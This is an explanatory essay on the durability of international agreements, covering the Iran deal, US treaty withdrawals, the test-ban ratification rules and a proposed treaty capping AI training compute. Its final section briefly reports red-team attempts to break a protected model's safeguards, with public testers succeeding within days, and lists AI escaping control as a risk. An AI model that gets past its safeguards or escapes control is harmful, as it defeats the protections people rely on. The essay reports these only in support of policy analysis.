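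Critics say the Iran nuclear deal was not worth keeping. Some limits on centrifuges would have ended after 10 years and the main limits on enrichment after 15, and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. In April 2018 Israel revealed an archive of Iranian documents about past nuclear weapons work, which Iran had denied doing.

The end dates in the Iran nuclear deal are a serious weakness, but they are a poor argument for the United States leaving in 2018, when the enrichment limits still had more than twelve years to run. Without the deal, Iran reached 60% enrichment by 2021, which the deal would have prohibited until 2031. The critics are more persuasive about politics, because a deal that one of the two main American parties opposed from the start was likely to end when that party won the presidency.

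### What else the United States has left

Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice, in 2020 and in January 2026, with Biden rejoining in between. Trump also gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). Biden cancelled that withdrawal before it took effect, but Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office. The United States left in January 2026, owing about $260 million in dues, according to WHO.

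That same month Trump ordered agencies to leave 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. It also lists the UN's register of arms sales and the International Solar Alliance, which India founded with France. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are not on the list, so the United States has stayed in the two main bodies that inspect for weapons. Trump's review is continuing, according to the same text.

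Ratification did not protect the climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, or the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which George W. Bush left in 2002. It may even make a treaty harder to rejoin. Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement in 30 days because earlier presidents had never treated it as needing Senate approval. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the climate convention on the basis of the 1992 vote or would need another two-thirds majority in the Senate.

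### Disputed Chinese and Indian promises

China and India have also faced accusations of breaking their commitments, without any change of government. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. In 2016 the security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun before the promise. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who they said had worked with China's security ministry to steal from more than 45 American companies and agencies. The US government said this broke the 2015 promise, and China denied it.

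The dispute continued in 2026. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) calls it "ironic" that Beijing asked both sides to honour their words at the May summit, citing industrial espionage among other complaints. Since the 2015 promise had no inspectors or agreed way to settle disputes, each government could stick to its own account.

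The lack of an exit clause did not stop India from suspending a binding treaty that its leaders decided no longer served them. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divided the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan, and it survived several wars. The two governments can end it only by making another treaty. India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, an attack India blamed on Pakistan. An arbitration court ruled that it still had authority over a dispute between the two countries despite the suspension, but India rejected the ruling.

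### A treaty that 44 countries must ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that included India, Pakistan and Israel. As a result, any one of the 44 could prevent the ban from taking effect for every country.

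More than 170 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force until nine specific others do. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

India objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and that the list put pressure on a country that had refused to join. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval needed 67. Many analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first, and Pakistan has little reason to join before India does.

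Long lists of required ratifiers are risky even if every country is fairly willing. Suppose each of the 44 countries has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 93%.

The treaty has still had some effect. Only North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations is already operating. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. In February 2026, an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the network said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a test explosion. An inspection might have helped to settle the question if China and the United States had ratified the treaty.

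### Ways to make a promise last

Governments can divide a bargain into small steps. If two countries exchange concessions worth 100 in ten stages, and each waits for the other to finish one stage before starting the next, the victim of a betrayal loses about 10. Iran and its negotiating partners did this with an interim deal in 2013, before attempting the larger one. Small steps work less well when one side's concession is hard to undo and the other's is easy to reverse, as when a country spends months removing centrifuges in return for sanctions relief that a president can end in a day.

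Domestic legislation can protect an international commitment from a new president, though not from a new Congress. In 2020 Congress passed a law to cut hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases covered by the Kigali Amendment, by 85%. Trump's administration can relax some of the rules under this law but cannot cancel the overall cut on its own. Laws that restrict withdrawal are less reliable. Congress required 120 days' warning before any exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory. In 2020 the first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal without waiting the 120 days, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, but no president has tested it.

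A government can also deliver benefits in advance. In the example at the start, moving the last two years' payments to the beginning would give the country 6 at once and 9 over the next three years. The country would then break even if the deal collapsed after three years, so it could accept the deal whatever the odds of that happening. But it could also take the money and leave.

The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years, but stopped after Congress tightened the law in 1978. When the two countries negotiated their later nuclear deal, India asked for protection against another cut-off, and the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to keep reactors running through one. Some European and other donors make legally binding pledges to fund vaccines over many years, and a special fund borrows against those pledges to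 pay for vaccines sooner. A similar fund could pay for laboratory inspections in poorer countries.

An agreement can avoid the test-ban treaty's problem if its rules let it take effect without every important state. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. Once 65 had ratified, the US Senate knew that the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and approved it five days before that date.

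An agreement without the main powers may achieve little, so negotiators could base the threshold for its taking effect on capability. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. If countries with 80% of the total had to join before the agreement took effect, the United States could block it but China could not. Raising the requirement to 90% would give both of them a veto, but still not India or Brazil.

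### When limits on AI should end

Governments may be more willing to accept limits on AI if they know how the limits will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how this could work for an agreement that caps the computation used to train a model. The paper surveys eight older arrangements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets out the conditions under which the world would no longer need it, and their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

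Finke judges possible conditions for lifting limits on AI by how well they track the danger, how easily everyone can check them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check, but AI may be no safer when it arrives, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents is also easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident, and the safety record of limited models is weak evidence about stronger ones.

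Progress in safety research tracks the danger best but is hard to measure. A treaty could relax its limits once testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful answers. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none broke through on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke through on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

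Finke therefore recommends deciding the conditions later:

1. The limits start at once and last five years.
2. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
3. If governments cannot agree on the conditions, they can extend the limits for two years or let them end.
4. A country can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

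The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice should give the remaining members time to respond if a country outside the agreement catches up.

This is a better plan than an open-ended pause, because a government can accept five years of limits without trusting the other side forever. But any five-year agreement will span at least one American presidential inauguration, so it would need support from both parties or some protection in domestic law. A fixed cap would also weaken as training became more efficient. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 32 times as much training after five years.

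The biggest weakness is that a country expecting to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide for everyone. That would remove any single country's veto, but India and Brazil would probably object if the group contained only the United States, China and a few allies.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with less computing power stay outside. The most likely justification for an early exit is that one of these outsiders obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. The UAE could become such a country through its planned imports of American chips. If every state that could obtain that many chips joined, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.
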